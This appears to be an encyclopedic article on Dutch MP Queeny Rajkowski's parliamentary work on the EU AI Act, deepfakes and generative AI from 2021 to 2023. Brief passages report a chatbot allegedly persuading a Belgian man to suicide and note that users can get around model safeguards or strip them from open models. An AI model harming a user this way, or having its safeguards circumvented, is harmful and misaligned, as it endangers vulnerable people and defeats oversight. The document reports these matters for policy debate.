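# Queeny Rajkowski on the EU AI Act and generative AI in the Dutch parliament

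## Her role in parliament and the first AI Act debates, 2021–2022

Queeny Rajkowski (born 1988) is a Dutch politician of the VVD, the market-liberal party of Mark Rutte, prime minister from 2010 to 2024. She studied public administration at Leiden, sat on Utrecht's municipal council from 2014 and worked from 2016 at Valtech, a digital services company, where she became head of learning and development. In March 2021 she won a seat in the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Her party made her its spokesperson on digitization, government IT, telecoms, cybersecurity and the intelligence service AIVD. Three weeks after she took her seat, the European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. She therefore spoke for the largest governing party on a law that its ministers were negotiating in Brussels.

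### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers of risk, with stricter rules for uses that can do more harm. It sets no new duties for spam filters. Anyone who makes a deepfake, a realistic but fabricated image, video or sound recording, must disclose the manipulation. A system that helps a public body decide who is entitled to benefits counts as high-risk, which brings heavy duties. The Act bans social scoring, in which an authority rates people's trustworthiness by their behaviour.

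In a letter to parliament, *Geannoteerde agenda formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022*, the VVD minister of economic affairs, Adriaansens (2022), listed what a high-risk system needs before anyone may sell or use it. The supplier must run a risk management system, meet standards for training data, write technical documentation and user instructions, keep logs of how the system performs and provide for human oversight. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its setting. A conformity assessment checks all this in advance, and in many cases the supplier carries it out itself.

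The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The member states settled their common position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Dutch debate in the first two years therefore focused on facial recognition, fraud detection and deepfakes, and hardly at all on chatbots. The member states and the European Parliament reached a political agreement in December 2023 that included new rules for general-purpose AI models, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

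### How the House steers a law it does not write

The House has no vote on EU regulations and can only try to influence the minister who negotiates for the Netherlands. The cabinet first sends the House its assessment of the Commission's proposal, then answers written questions from the party groups. Before each Telecom Council, the meeting of EU ministers for telecoms and digital policy, the minister sends an agenda with the Dutch position on each item, and the House's committee for Digital Affairs debates it. Members who want to table motions can then call a short plenary debate, with two minutes per speaker. A motion is a request to the government that the House votes on, and it carries political weight but is not legally binding. Before the vote, the minister either advises against the motion or leaves it to the House's judgement, sometimes only on the condition that it is read as the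 minister interprets it.

Stef Blok, the VVD minister who handled the file in 2021, pointed out in the committee debate of 24 November 2021 that the AI Act needed only a qualified majority of member states, so the Netherlands could not block it (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2021). He said Dutch ministers had to build coalitions and would be outvoted if those were too small. He gave privacy as an example of a subject on which the Netherlands, often with Germany, wanted stricter rules than most member states. Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV, a radical-right party, had complained that members had to judge draft articles that nobody had yet made public.

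Timing is the other weakness. Days before the Council of 6 December 2022, Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party (SP) tabled a motion to give anyone facing a decision made with AI an understandable explanation of it, including the data behind it. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Telecomraad 6 december 2022* (2022), state secretary Alexandra van Huffelen shared the aim but advised against the motion because too few other member states supported the point for the Council text to change. She suggested that members contact their colleagues in the European Parliament. Leijten replied that she had raised the subject in about eight out of ten debates on digital affairs. Rajkowski was not among the three members who spoke in that plenary debate.

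### The VVD group's questions, September 2021

The cabinet received the first round of written questions on 10 September 2021 and answered on 15 October, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021). Seven party groups took part. The report attributes the VVD's questions to "the members of the VVD group" without naming an individual. Rajkowski may well have drafted them as spokesperson, but only the points she repeated in debate can safely be attributed to her.

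Most of the VVD's questions in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021) concern cost, paperwork and legal clarity. The Commission had estimated that compliance would cost the developer of a high-risk system about €10,000. The VVD group asked what analysis this figure was based on and whether it varied by type of system or company, and urged the cabinet to raise the concern about small firms in the negotiations. It also asked how long a conformity assessment would take and whether the assessment would interrupt a company's operations. Because a "substantial" change to a system would trigger a new assessment, the group asked which changes counted as substantial.

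The VVD group asked how the Commission's concept of AI compared with the scientific one and what criteria would bring a system under the law. It also doubted whether high-risk systems could be separated so neatly from those with only transparency duties. It welcomed regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which a developer and a regulator work out how a new system can meet the law, but asked whether they were only for small firms and how they related to the ordinary assessment. The proposal required every member state to appoint a national supervisor alongside supervisors for particular sectors. The group suggested one central authority to avoid gaps, and asked which body the cabinet had in mind and whether it would have enough money, staff and knowledge.

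Some of the group's questions pointed towards more protection. It wanted people to be able to examine how an algorithm had contributed to a public decision, so they could judge whether the outcome was lawful. It thought member states should have some say over which systems count as high-risk. It also asked the cabinet to try to get deepfake technology added to the high-risk list.

Like the VVD, the Christian Democrats (CDA), the PVV and D66, the VVD's social-liberal coalition partner, asked about burdens on small innovative companies. D66 differed from the VVD on the prohibitions. It asked whether the ban on social scoring should also cover private parties and whether biometric identification, the recognition of people by face or other bodily features, was desirable in public space at all. It also wanted the Act to protect other vulnerable groups besides children and people with disabilities.

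The parties further left pressed harder. GroenLinks, the green left party, asked whether facial recognition on footage delayed by ten seconds would escape a ban that covered only "real-time" use. It wanted outside checks on suppliers' self-assessments, and it wanted citizens to have the right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions and the right to contest them. The SP asked why Uber could still have its drivers and customers rated if governments could not run rating systems, and called self-regulation wholly insufficient for such risky systems. Volt, a pan-European party, thought the definition of high-risk was too narrow.

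The VVD did not ask about facial recognition or social scoring, and it sought no further ban. These omissions are weak evidence of its position, since a group may leave a subject to others. But the VVD asked for only one extension of the high-risk list by name, deepfakes, which was also the one Rajkowski took up herself.

### Her own speeches and the motion with Leijten

In the committee debate of 24 November 2021, Rajkowski opened her speech with a line from the American computer scientist Pedro Domingos. People worry that computers will become clever and take over, she said, while in reality the computer is terribly stupid "but has already taken over the world". She said algorithms could help detect disease and fraud, catch criminals and prevent accidents. Most of her examples of harm concerned consumers, who might pay more than their neighbours for the same product or see the price of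 a medicine jump because a model predicts that they need it. She also gave the example of someone wrongly marked as a fraudster, a sensitive one in the Netherlands, where the tax authority had done this to thousands of parents.

On the proposal itself, Rajkowski said the VVD agreed with stricter duties for high-risk systems, to protect safety, health and fundamental rights. She said the regulation should explicitly classify deepfake technology as high-risk. She also asked the cabinet to share with the House the results of its "SME test", a consultation in which small firms judge whether a planned rule is workable. Van Weerdenburg endorsed the concern about small firms and doubted that 27 countries could ever produce a light text. The D66 and Volt speakers spoke mainly about facial recognition, a compulsory human rights test and systems that sort people by ethnicity or political leaning. The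 report on the small firms' panel reached parliament a year later, as an annex to Adriaansens' letter of 23 November 2022.

Rajkowski made few statements about the Act in 2022. When the committee met on 31 May 2022 to prepare for the next Telecom Council, she spoke first and said she had left AI aside because a full debate due in the autumn would do the subject more justice. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022) records that other parties did discuss it. GroenLinks called it unacceptable that suppliers would check their own systems, and D66 wanted an independent body to do it. Adriaansens named three Dutch priorities: a clearly bounded high-risk category, sandboxes that small firms could use in practice, and more openness to citizens about high-risk AI. The first two match questions the VVD group had asked the year before. This does not prove that the group influenced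 the cabinet, because the group had endorsed questions the cabinet was already putting to the Commission.

In the same debate, Leijten raised the point that seems to have led to the motion. The Act would create a European database of high-risk systems, and she feared it would work like product approval, with the most permissive country setting the standard for all. She drew a comparison with gambling and asked whether the Netherlands could refuse a system that another country had allowed, but Adriaansens had no answer ready.

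Two days later, on 2 June 2022, *Motie van de leden Leijten en Rajkowski* (Leijten and Rajkowski, 2022; 21 501-33, nr. 935) asked the government to argue in the negotiations that "national supervision and/or national application of algorithms must be possible", even with a European market. Its preamble recalls an earlier House decision that data sharing should put care for people and privacy before speed and competitive interests. Rajkowski's signature is notable for a market-liberal spokesperson. The motion is also in some tension with the VVD group's 2021 questions, which had welcomed some national room in enforcement but worried about its effect on a level playing field.

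Leijten read the motion out, and Rajkowski gave no separate argument for it. Her closest remark, made in the same debate but about another file, was that any transfer of powers to Europe deserves extra scrutiny. The Tweede Kamer's *Telecomraad d.d. 3 juni 2022* (2022) shows that Adriaansens then narrowed the motion by reading it as a request about the AI Act. On her reading, national supervisors would have a large role, member states that disagreed about interpretation would consult each other, and the Commission would make the final decision. She left the motion, read this way, to the House. Leijten accepted this but said the aim was wider, namely that the Netherlands could refuse an algorithm even if Brussels required it. The House voted the same afternoon, and the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Telecomraad d.d. 3 juni 2022* (2022) lists eighteen groups in favour, from the SP to the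 far right, and none against.

The government reported on the motion in its letter of 23 November 2022, ahead of the Council of 6 December. Adriaansens wrote that the Netherlands had pushed for national supervision and that the compromise text provided for one or more supervisors in each country. A European AI Board of member states would support these supervisors in cross-border cases and advise on interpretation. She added that the Netherlands had secured a clarification that member states still had room to make their own choices about the use of AI systems.

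The supervisors were hardly a gain, since the Commission's original proposal already required them. The clarification comes closer to what Leijten had wanted, but the letter names no clause and gives no example of a system that the Netherlands could now refuse. The motion's effect is therefore hard to measure. According to the letter, Dutch requests also led to more specific results: sandboxes from which companies and regulators could learn more, a duty on public bodies to register their use of high-risk AI, and a right to complain to a supervisor. These results addressed points raised by several parties.

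### The deepfake motion

Rajkowski's firmest intervention of 2022 came outside the AI Act file, in the budget debate of 14 November. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2022), she described the VVD as generally "tech-optimistic" and granted that deepfakes had good uses in films and games. But she said that 96% of deepfake videos online were revenge pornography, and that fakes could also sway an election or start a war. She wanted the technology restricted as precisely as possible and "partly banned". She and her VVD colleague Ulysse Ellian had begun drafting a bill, but it touched so many legal codes that she preferred to have more experts look at it. Justice minister Dilan Yeşilgöz, also of the VVD, promised to respond before the end of the year to a study that recommended a ban in certain cases. Rajkowski tabled her motion anyway, saying the House did not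 want to wait any longer. The motion (36 200-VII, nr. 59) is milder than her speech. It asks the government to examine in 2023 how "certain forms" of deepfake technology can be countered and how to make election interference through disinformation a crime. It does not use the word "ban" or mention an exception for businesses with a legitimate use, which she had raised as a possibility in the newspaper AD that day. Members of Volt, the CDA, D66, the ChristenUnie and GroenLinks signed it with the two VVD members, and the House adopted it that month. In a year she had moved from asking for a high-risk label to asking for a partial prohibition. The compromise text of the AI Act, as Adriaansens summarised it for parliament nine days after the debate, required the makers of deepfakes to disclose the manipulation.

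## Her response to ChatGPT, January to April 2023

In May 2022 Rajkowski had saved her remarks for a full debate on AI, which took place on 25 January 2023. She had requested it before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its subject was still the cabinet's response to *Opgave AI*, a 2021 report by the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the government on long-term questions. ChatGPT had been public for eight weeks by then, and every member who spoke brought it up. The Tweede Kamer's record lists only four members present: Rajkowski, Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV, Kauthar Bouchallikh of GroenLinks and Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66, who also chaired.

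That day the newspaper AD published an opinion article that Rajkowski had submitted with her VVD colleague Mariëlle Paul. A chatbot had written all of it. Rajkowski told the committee that they wanted to show how advanced the technology already was, and that people could not tell real from fake here either. She said people should know what AI can do but also be able to withstand its drawbacks, including in schools. Her worry about telling real from fake had also been behind her deepfake motion two months earlier, though this time she did not ask for a ban. The article showed that a chatbot could produce a publishable opinion piece, but it was thin evidence that people could not tell the difference, because she reported no test of whether readers had noticed.

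Later in the debate, state secretary Van Huffelen also demonstrated ChatGPT. She had asked it one of GroenLinks's questions, about a regulator's budget, and read out the reply, which she called fantastic but entirely empty. She said the algorithms that choose what people see on social media worried her more than ChatGPT because outsiders understood them less.

### Her case for AI

Rajkowski's speech treated AI mainly as an opportunity. She said the Netherlands held a unique position in AI and could become a leader, which she called a "bitter necessity". She argued that the country's future earnings depended on it, as did protecting small firms and residents from the market power that the US and China had built on data. On health care, she mentioned robots that can play a person's favourite song or a game with them when they come home. She said AI could already detect some diseases better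 than a doctor, and that 60% of medicines now came from computer systems rather than laboratories. She gave no source for that figure, which is implausible if taken literally, because someone still has to make and test a drug designed by a computer.

In the second round, Rajkowski returned to the US and China. She said some rankings put the Netherlands third in the world in AI, but it would never catch up with the two leaders because they invested so much more. She argued that it should therefore concentrate on what it and Europe did well, which she saw as norms, values and "human-centred AI", and persuade Brussels to do the same. The minister, Adriaansens, had told D66 that investment in AI in the EU came to an estimated €20 billion a year, about €1 billion of it from the Commission. Adriaansens said this was a lot by European standards, but whether it was enough compared with the US and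 China remained an open question.

Rajkowski's most specific complaint was about data sharing. She asked whether organisations in fields such as health care held back data for fear of making a mistake, and stressed that she meant things that people "are allowed to do but don't dare". The VVD was not asking to loosen the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Her example was a man who had built an AI tool to relieve courts of simple cases at a time of staff shortages. By her account, he had approval at every level, up to the regulator, and the GDPR allowed him to use the data for testing. The organisations that held the data still refused to share it because they feared being blamed for a leak. She said she had heard many such stories.

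Adriaansens agreed that fear played a part but said there were real barriers too. Often the holder of the data alone decides who may use it, and she expected the EU's coming Data Act to give users of cloud services and connected devices clearer rights. She also pointed to data-sharing projects in logistics and care. She thought it would help to put Rajkowski's examples to the regulator, which could tell organisations more clearly what the law permits. The exchange relied on anecdotes from people who wanted data, and the organisations that had refused them were not there to explain why.

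Rajkowski asked how preparations were going for regulatory sandboxes, which the VVD group had welcomed in 2021. Adriaansens called the cabinet "a believer" and said each trial would have to produce a report, which the government would share so that companies outside the sandbox could learn from it. She gave no opening date because her ministry was still working out the design with the supervisors.

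Rajkowski also took up a WRR proposal for an AI certificate. Two mathematicians at Delft University of Technology, Marieke Kootte and Vandana Dwarka, had told her they wanted to go further and create a profession of AI engineers, whose training and exams would cover values and human rights as well as code. Rajkowski backed the idea. Adriaansens replied that the Netherlands AI Coalition, a partnership of about 500 companies, public bodies and research institutions, was already developing a certificate for professionals, and promised to ask the technical universities for their ideas.

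### Three requests for Brussels

Rajkowski said that AI in the wrong hands could harm people, companies and the country, so the VVD wanted to watch the ethics closely. She argued that the rules should come from the EU, because Brussels sets ethical standards that the rest of the world follows. Separate Dutch rules, she said, would apply only in the Netherlands, add bureaucracy and slow innovation.

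This is in tension with the motion she had signed with Leijten in June 2022, at least on Leijten's broader interpretation of it. Rajkowski did not mention the motion in January.

She then asked the minister to press for three things in Europe. The first was that people should always know when they are talking to a system instead of a person, whether they are dealing with a company or the government. Adriaansens answered that the AI Act already provided for this. The duty to tell people would not apply where the use of AI was obvious from the context, which she admitted was a grey area. Anyone in doubt could complain to the supervisor, though Adriaansens would rather settle the matter beforehand.

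Rajkowski's second request was for closer cooperation among like-minded countries. She named Singapore, Japan and Canada alongside the EU, and asked how the cabinet would carry out the WRR's advice to practise "AI diplomacy". In response, Adriaansens listed talks with the US on technical standards, the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD's principles, UNESCO's recommendations, the AI treaty that the Council of Europe was negotiating, and a ministerial conference on military AI that the Netherlands would host in February. Rajkowski said afterwards that halfway through the list she had thought "never mind", because enough was happening already.

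Her third request, also made on behalf of the Party for the Animals, concerned value alignment, which she described as a way to ensure that advanced AI always keeps acting on values "that we observe and find important". She said that how to build this in was an important question, but she did not try to answer it. Both parties wanted ethical guidance to come first wherever AI had a large impact on people, their surroundings or society, and did not want companies to be free to market such techniques without it.

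This was the most unusual of the three for a parliamentary debate, and it received the vaguest answer. Adriaansens thanked the parties for an "innovative suggestion" and said she would take it into the EU negotiations. She did not say which article it might affect or what a developer would have to do. At the end of the meeting, the chair read out five cabinet commitments, on subjects such as the environmental effects of digitization and the monitoring of digital skills. None concerned value alignment, data sharing or sandboxes.

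### Flower trolleys and human rights

Rajkowski showed how she would apply risk-based regulation when Bouchallikh asked whether the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP), which had just taken on coordinating the supervision of algorithms, had enough money. She said she had visited the flower auction, where engineers were using AI to develop self-driving flower trolleys. She thought that this had less impact on human rights than other uses of AI, and that a supervisor therefore needed to know the sector as well as privacy law and human rights. The VVD had already asked the cabinet for a letter on the subject.

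The example fairly illustrates the AI Act's logic but overlooks safety, which the Act also protects. A self-driving trolley can injure someone, so a low impact on human rights does not by itself make a system low-risk. Her conclusion about sector knowledge still holds. Bouchallikh welcomed the point but returned to funding, saying earlier research had found that the AP needed about twice its budget for its existing tasks. Van Huffelen replied that the AP would get €1 million for the new task that year and €3.6 million the next, and promised an annual review.

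Bouchallikh's main demands concerned rights. She wanted the human rights test for algorithms to be compulsory, binding and transparent. Van Huffelen confirmed that the member states' text of the AI Act obliged developers of high-risk systems to test for effects on fundamental rights, safety and health, and said in the second round that this also covered police and border control. Bouchallikh also wanted a ban on algorithms that work with origin or ethnicity, and recalled a motion the House had adopted after the childcare benefits scandal. In reply, she learned that ministries were listing the risk models they used and that five had finished. Rajkowski did not respond to either demand.

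Dekker-Abdulaziz asked the question most relevant to Rajkowski's argument about Dutch rules, which was what would happen if a country wanted to protect human rights better than other member states, and whether the Act would punish it. Adriaansens avoided the legal question and gave a political answer. She said stricter national rules might be tempting but would be "very damaging" to the Dutch position in the long run, so the country should bring others along in Europe. When Dekker-Abdulaziz pressed her on the case of an insurer whose AI excludes people, Adriaansens said the national supervisor could intervene and raise the case with the European AI Board, but that it was not yet clear whether this would work.

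Dekker-Abdulaziz also asked how copyright applied to the texts and photos that chatbots draw on. Adriaansens said the rules covered ChatGPT too, "so that is not allowed", but were hard to apply. The government later took a softer view in answers of 27 June 2024, which the Tweede Kamer published. It wrote that training on protected works probably fell under an exception for text and data mining if the developer had lawful access and the rights holder had not opted out.

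Van Weerdenburg praised Rajkowski for speaking passionately about opportunities when others, in her view, talked too much about bans. She criticised the cabinet for taking a year to answer the WRR and called its response "window dressing", full of plans, dialogues and working groups. The WRR had recommended a coordination centre for AI, but the cabinet had declined to set one up because it thought existing bodies already did this work.

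In the second round Rajkowski complimented the ministers and said they had answered the VVD's questions to its satisfaction. When Van Weerdenburg objected, Rajkowski said that something new happened in AI every four months, so parts of a 2021 report could well be out of date. She thought the coordination centre already existed in another form, as regular talks among senior officials from different ministries. She also credited the Netherlands with securing a complaints procedure in the AI Act. She added that she was not entirely satisfied and still worried about the market power of China and the US. When Van Weerdenburg asked for a short plenary debate in which to table motions, Rajkowski said she did not need one.

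### The change of emphasis in March

In the debate on 28 March, she began by quoting two sentences that chatbots had unexpectedly produced in recent weeks: "I want to be human" and "Please be my friend." The Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* records that she then cited a report in that morning's De Telegraaf about a young man in Belgium who had killed himself, allegedly after a chatbot persuaded him to. She said the VVD had asked for a debate on AI to discuss its benefits as well as its risks, and she still expected it to help with labour shortages, health care and perhaps the climate. But the shock of these examples had led her to table a motion.

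In *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Rajkowski en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, the version of their motion on which the House voted, Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) noted that AI was developing ever faster and more people were using it, while the AI Act and new rules on product liability could still take a while. They asked the cabinet to list the harms and excesses that AI use could bring to Dutch society, to talk to organisations about how they were taking responsibility for reducing the risks ahead of the Act, and to report to the House by the summer of 2023. They did not ask for a Dutch law or a ban, which fits Rajkowski's view in January that binding rules should come from Brussels.

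Van Weerdenburg questioned the examples, asking what the users had typed before the chatbot said it wanted to be human. She suggested that someone might have told it that it was a person trapped inside a chatbot and asked how it would cope. Rajkowski granted that this was quite possible, but said that more and more people were using chatbots for their work and that the output should meet ethical standards whatever the question. If someone asks for a discriminatory algorithm, she said, the chatbot should answer "no, I can't do that". Van Weerdenburg agreed but insisted that AI could not yet think or talk autonomously, and that the alarming stories came from the input. Rajkowski replied with "garbage in, garbage out" and said that input always matters, including the underlying data.

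Van Weerdenburg wanted to explain why a chatbot produces a disturbing sentence, but neither she nor Rajkowski had the full conversations that could have settled it. Rajkowski was instead setting a standard for the product, and such a standard has to hold for leading or malicious questions too, because those test it. She was describing value alignment, though she did not use the term. She told the House that her motion was about this, but its text does not mention the outputs of chatbots or the values they should follow.

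Dekker-Abdulaziz tabled her own motion, saying the government's 2019 action plan for AI was far out of date. In the final version, Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski (2023) wrote that the government should produce an integrated vision of the use, potential and risks of new AI products such as generative AI. Adriaansens said she shared Rajkowski's worries and thought a vision was a very good idea, and she left both motions to the House. She advised against a third motion, in which Van Weerdenburg asked for the WRR's coordination centre.

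Before the vote on 4 April, Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz each signed the other's motion. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023) lists nineteen groups in favour of both, including the PVV, and only the small Van Haga group against. The House rejected the proposed coordination centre, which fifteen groups supported. The four governing parties, including the VVD and D66, voted against it, although Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked the cabinet in January to consider a centre of expertise.

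### The government's vision of January 2024

The cabinet sent its vision on generative AI to the House on 18 January 2024. Of the three cabinet members who signed the covering letter, only Adriaansens belonged to the VVD. The letter, the Government of the Netherlands' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024), states that the vision fulfilled the Dekker-Abdulaziz and Rajkowski motion. It also sets out four principles: generative AI in the Netherlands should be safe, be fair, serve human wellbeing and autonomy, and contribute to sustainability and prosperity.

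Six lines of action follow, from cooperation to supervision. The most concrete items are GPT-NL, an open Dutch language model, and a government team that develops public tools to test AI for problems such as bias. Many others were still being studied, including a national test facility and an advisory body on AI. The cabinet left most decisions on possible new measures and their funding to its successor.

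The vision meets the request for a description of uses, potential and risks. GroenLinks and the Labour Party (PvdA), by then a joint group, thought it lacked decisions. In written questions of February 2024, which the Tweede Kamer published, they said it lacked a clear choice between opportunities and risks, and they wanted far-reaching regulation of the market before the country made full use of the technology. D66 wanted more on start-ups and a clearer push for AI in health care. The government's reply to GroenLinks-PvdA relied largely on the AI Act.

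The government treated Rajkowski's own motion more cautiously. Its annex, *Overzicht moties en toezeggingen die betrekking hebben op de overheidsbrede visie*, lists both motions under a heading for those "(partly)" settled or addressed, without specifying which parts remained open. The full document, *The government-wide vision on Generative AI of the Netherlands* (2024), includes the inventory of harms, covering bias, breaches of privacy and copyright, loss of skills, dependence on a few American companies, job losses, disinformation and energy use. But the cabinet limited the document to generative AI, whereas Rajkowski had asked about AI in general.

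It is less clear that the cabinet met her second request, for talks with organisations. It consulted companies, AI developers, public bodies, researchers and citizens while it prepared the vision, but the purpose of those talks was to develop government policy. She had wanted to know what steps companies had taken to reduce risks ahead of the Act, and the covering letter mentions none. The vision also appeared months after her deadline of summer 2023. The annex repeats that deadline and lists no earlier report.

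The covering letter is also relevant to the three requests she made in January 2023. Under the political agreement on the AI Act, providers of generative AI would have to make clear that people are dealing with AI or that AI made the content. This satisfies her first request, although the draft already included the duty to disclose chatbots before she asked. The cabinet promised to work with like-minded countries on human rights and security in the Council of Europe, the G7 and the United Nations.

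There was less progress on value alignment. The letter repeatedly mentions public values but never uses the term "value alignment". The vision comes closest to the subject when it describes how developers train a model. The model first learns patterns from large amounts of data, and developers then adjust it with feedback from people, partly so that it gives socially acceptable answers. The cabinet added that users could sometimes get around such safeguards fairly easily, and that anyone could remove them from models whose makers publish the parameters. In March, Rajkowski had described a chatbot that refuses a harmful request however the user words it, which was therefore still some way off by the government's account.

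The VVD group submitted questions about the vision in February 2024, without naming an individual member. It asked how the government would handle generative AI's energy use on a crowded power grid, and whether non-European language models could contribute to discrimination. It also asked whether the AP had enough capacity to enforce the GDPR, a concern Bouchallikh had raised a year earlier.

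## The final AI Act negotiations, May to December 2023

While the cabinet worked on its vision of generative AI, the AI Act reached its last stage, the trilogue, in which the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission negotiate a single text. Foundation models were one of the hardest subjects. These are large models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that other companies build into their products. The Commission had not provided for them in its 2021 proposal, and the member states and the Parliament had since each added rules based on different principles.

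### Two approaches to foundation models

The Parliament wanted the Act itself to set duties for the makers of foundation models, which it defined as models trained on broad data with a lot of computing power and adaptable to many tasks. The member states' text covered general-purpose AI systems, and it set requirements only where people could use such a system for a high-risk purpose and the provider allowed it. The cabinet explained the difference in answers of 20 October 2023, which the Tweede Kamer published. The member states' requirements would be similar in type to those for other high-risk systems. Because these did not fit general-purpose systems exactly, the Commission would adapt them later in implementing acts, the detailed rules it makes under an existing law.

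This gave the Commission time to draft the requirements carefully, but companies would not know them when the Act was adopted. Another weakness of the member states' text was that a provider could avoid the requirements by forbidding high-risk use, as long as it did so in good faith.

The texts also differed on what happened when someone other than the maker put the system to a high-risk use. If a company used a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the member states' text made that company the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that go with it. The chatbot's maker had to give the company the help and information it needed to comply. Under the Parliament's text, the company took on these duties only if it made a substantial technical change to the system. If it used the chatbot unmodified, the Act would not regulate that use. The cabinet called this a gap and wanted the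 final Act to close it. The Parliament's text was stricter in another respect, as it did not let the maker opt out by forbidding high-risk use.

The Dutch position took something from each side. The cabinet preferred the member states' definition because it was based on what people could do with a system, and expected a definition based on the technical model to become outdated sooner. It also thought that some duties, such as reducing risks, worked better when applied to the specific system than to the underlying model. But it wanted model makers to give other developers more information, which it said would help those developers innovate without slowing innovation by the model makers. It also believed that some complex general-purpose systems could be dangerous in any context, so that they or their underlying models needed their own requirements. It mentioned compulsory self-regulation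 through codes of conduct, external audits and checks by supervisors as possibilities. These options differ greatly in strictness, and in October the cabinet had not yet chosen between them.

### The debate of 30 May 2023

Rajkowski said only a few sentences about AI at the committee's 30 May 2023 meeting to prepare for the next Telecom Council. Each group had three minutes, and she spent most of hers on the Cyber Resilience Act, a proposed EU law on the security of digital products. According to the Tweede Kamer's record, she backed the cabinet's wish to move quickly on the AI Act and said "we need it now, today." She regretted that it was taking so long and offered the ministers all the support they needed.

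In her general remarks, Rajkowski said that politicians had underestimated digital threats for far too long, and that supervisors had lacked the means to protect people and small firms from big tech, cybercriminals and states such as China. She was glad that Europe was changing this but did not want the Netherlands to add rules of its own. On the Cyber Resilience Act, she complained that the same open-source product might or might not be covered, depending on whether someone sold it with paid support. She said everyone had backed the aim of the GDPR too, but the past few years had shown that its rules could be clearer.

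Van Weerdenburg asked Rajkowski whether such laws would drive services out of Europe, noting that Google had not released its chatbot Bard in the EU. ChatGPT might be next, Van Weerdenburg said, and then people would be back to pen and paper. Rajkowski replied that the VVD did not want to push out large companies or innovations, and that she used Instagram and WhatsApp herself. But she said politicians had left the internet alone for too long because they thought it was run by "cute boys in an attic room in Silicon Valley". She said she was tired of online hate and intimidation, and of Twitter, which had sent a note instead of attending a House hearing.

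Rajkowski took no side on foundation models. Van Weerdenburg told the minister, Adriaansens, that the European Parliament was heading towards treating all generative AI as high-risk, regardless of its use. Adriaansens first answered that the Parliament's addition was new and needed study. When pressed, she said the Netherlands supported rules for foundation models as its starting point and would make sure they left room for innovation. Bouchallikh wanted the makers of large models to report their climate impact and meet compulsory environmental standards. Adriaansens was positive about the Parliament's milder proposal to require developers to make such models as energy-efficient as possible.

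Adriaansens also said that a trilogue usually took a year to a year and a half. Van Huffelen hoped this one would be shorter, and it took a little over six months.

### Three rounds of written questions

In the autumn the committee questioned the ministers mostly in writing. The cabinet had fallen in July, and an election followed on 22 November. As in 2021, the VVD's questions are recorded under the group's name, although some refer to Rajkowski's motions.

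In the round of 11 September, the VVD group mainly asked how far the trilogue had come, how the Dutch position had developed compared with those of other countries, and which subjects the cabinet would press. It also asked what the cabinet was doing about recommendation algorithms, the systems that choose what people see online, which Rajkowski and Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked it to curb in a motion. The cabinet replied on 2 October that Spain, which was chairing the Council of member states, was doing everything it could to finish quickly, but that the agendas became known only shortly before each meeting. The Dutch priorities included a duty to notify citizens, transparency requirements for large multi-purpose systems and a role for several sector supervisors. The Netherlands had also told Spain that it supported the European Parliament's wish to class recommendation algorithms as high-risk.

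D66 asked for a timetable and learned there was none. The PVV compared the minister's report to a school newspaper and wanted numbers and names instead of phrases like "some member states". The cabinet refused to name countries because they sometimes shared their positions in confidence, and disclosure could conflict with the interests of the state. The PVV also said some countries had reacted to ChatGPT with panic, called Italy's temporary ban the low point, and asked how the EU would avoid falling behind on language models. The cabinet answered that any requirements would also apply to non-European companies selling in Europe. It acknowledged that small providers often found rules harder to follow than large ones did, and promised practical guides and sandboxes. In September, the VVD group had asked about small firms only in connection with the Cyber Resilience Act.

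In its October questions, the group argued that anyone who wanted to use general-purpose AI for a high-risk purpose needed information that only the provider could supply, so the AI Act had to oblige providers to share it. It asked whether this duty would cover all users or only those with a high-risk use, and what information providers would have to share. The cabinet answered that under the member states' text the duty covered only high-risk uses, because the Act set no additional requirements for other uses. The article did not list the information, but the Commission could do so later.

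The VVD group also asked how the Dutch position compared with those of France and Germany, and the cabinet again would not discuss other countries. The group wanted clear, practical rules that small and new companies could comply with, because it feared that the volume of regulation would deter newcomers. It also did not want to delay the Act unnecessarily. When it asked how the cabinet would keep the rules feasible and proportionate for these companies, the cabinet pointed to sandboxes and to clear information before the Act took effect.

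The PVV asked the cabinet to side with Germany, which had circulated an informal paper on foundation models in September. The party thought it was much too early to regulate these models and that any restriction would slow innovation. D66 asked why the member states wanted to leave the requirements to implementing acts, but most of its questions were about protection. It thought real-time facial recognition went too far and supported the Parliament's proposed ban on predictive algorithms for the police. The cabinet opposed that ban but wanted to put all such systems on the high-risk list. It also wanted narrower exceptions to the ban on real-time biometric identification by the police. One exception covered offences with a prison sentence of at least five years, and the cabinet feared that a country could criminalise people's sexual orientation and then use the exception against them.

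The D66 group also pressed harder than the VVD group for watermarks on AI-generated content, which both had supported in a motion. The VVD group said it was pleased that the cabinet was pursuing them. D66 pointed out that the Act only required users to disclose that content was artificial, and that the disclosure could disappear as soon as someone else reused the material.

By the last round, on 27 November, the dispute over foundation models had become public. France, Germany and Italy wanted to rely on codes of conduct. D66 asked the cabinet to promise not to accept self-regulation as sufficient, and the SP asked about a compromise the Commission had proposed. The VVD group instead asked what proactive and concrete help new companies could expect, so that the rules would not discourage them. The cabinet said it was already preparing sandboxes and would try to limit the cost of compliance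 for small firms. It also mentioned test facilities where companies could bring a system into line with the Act before selling it.

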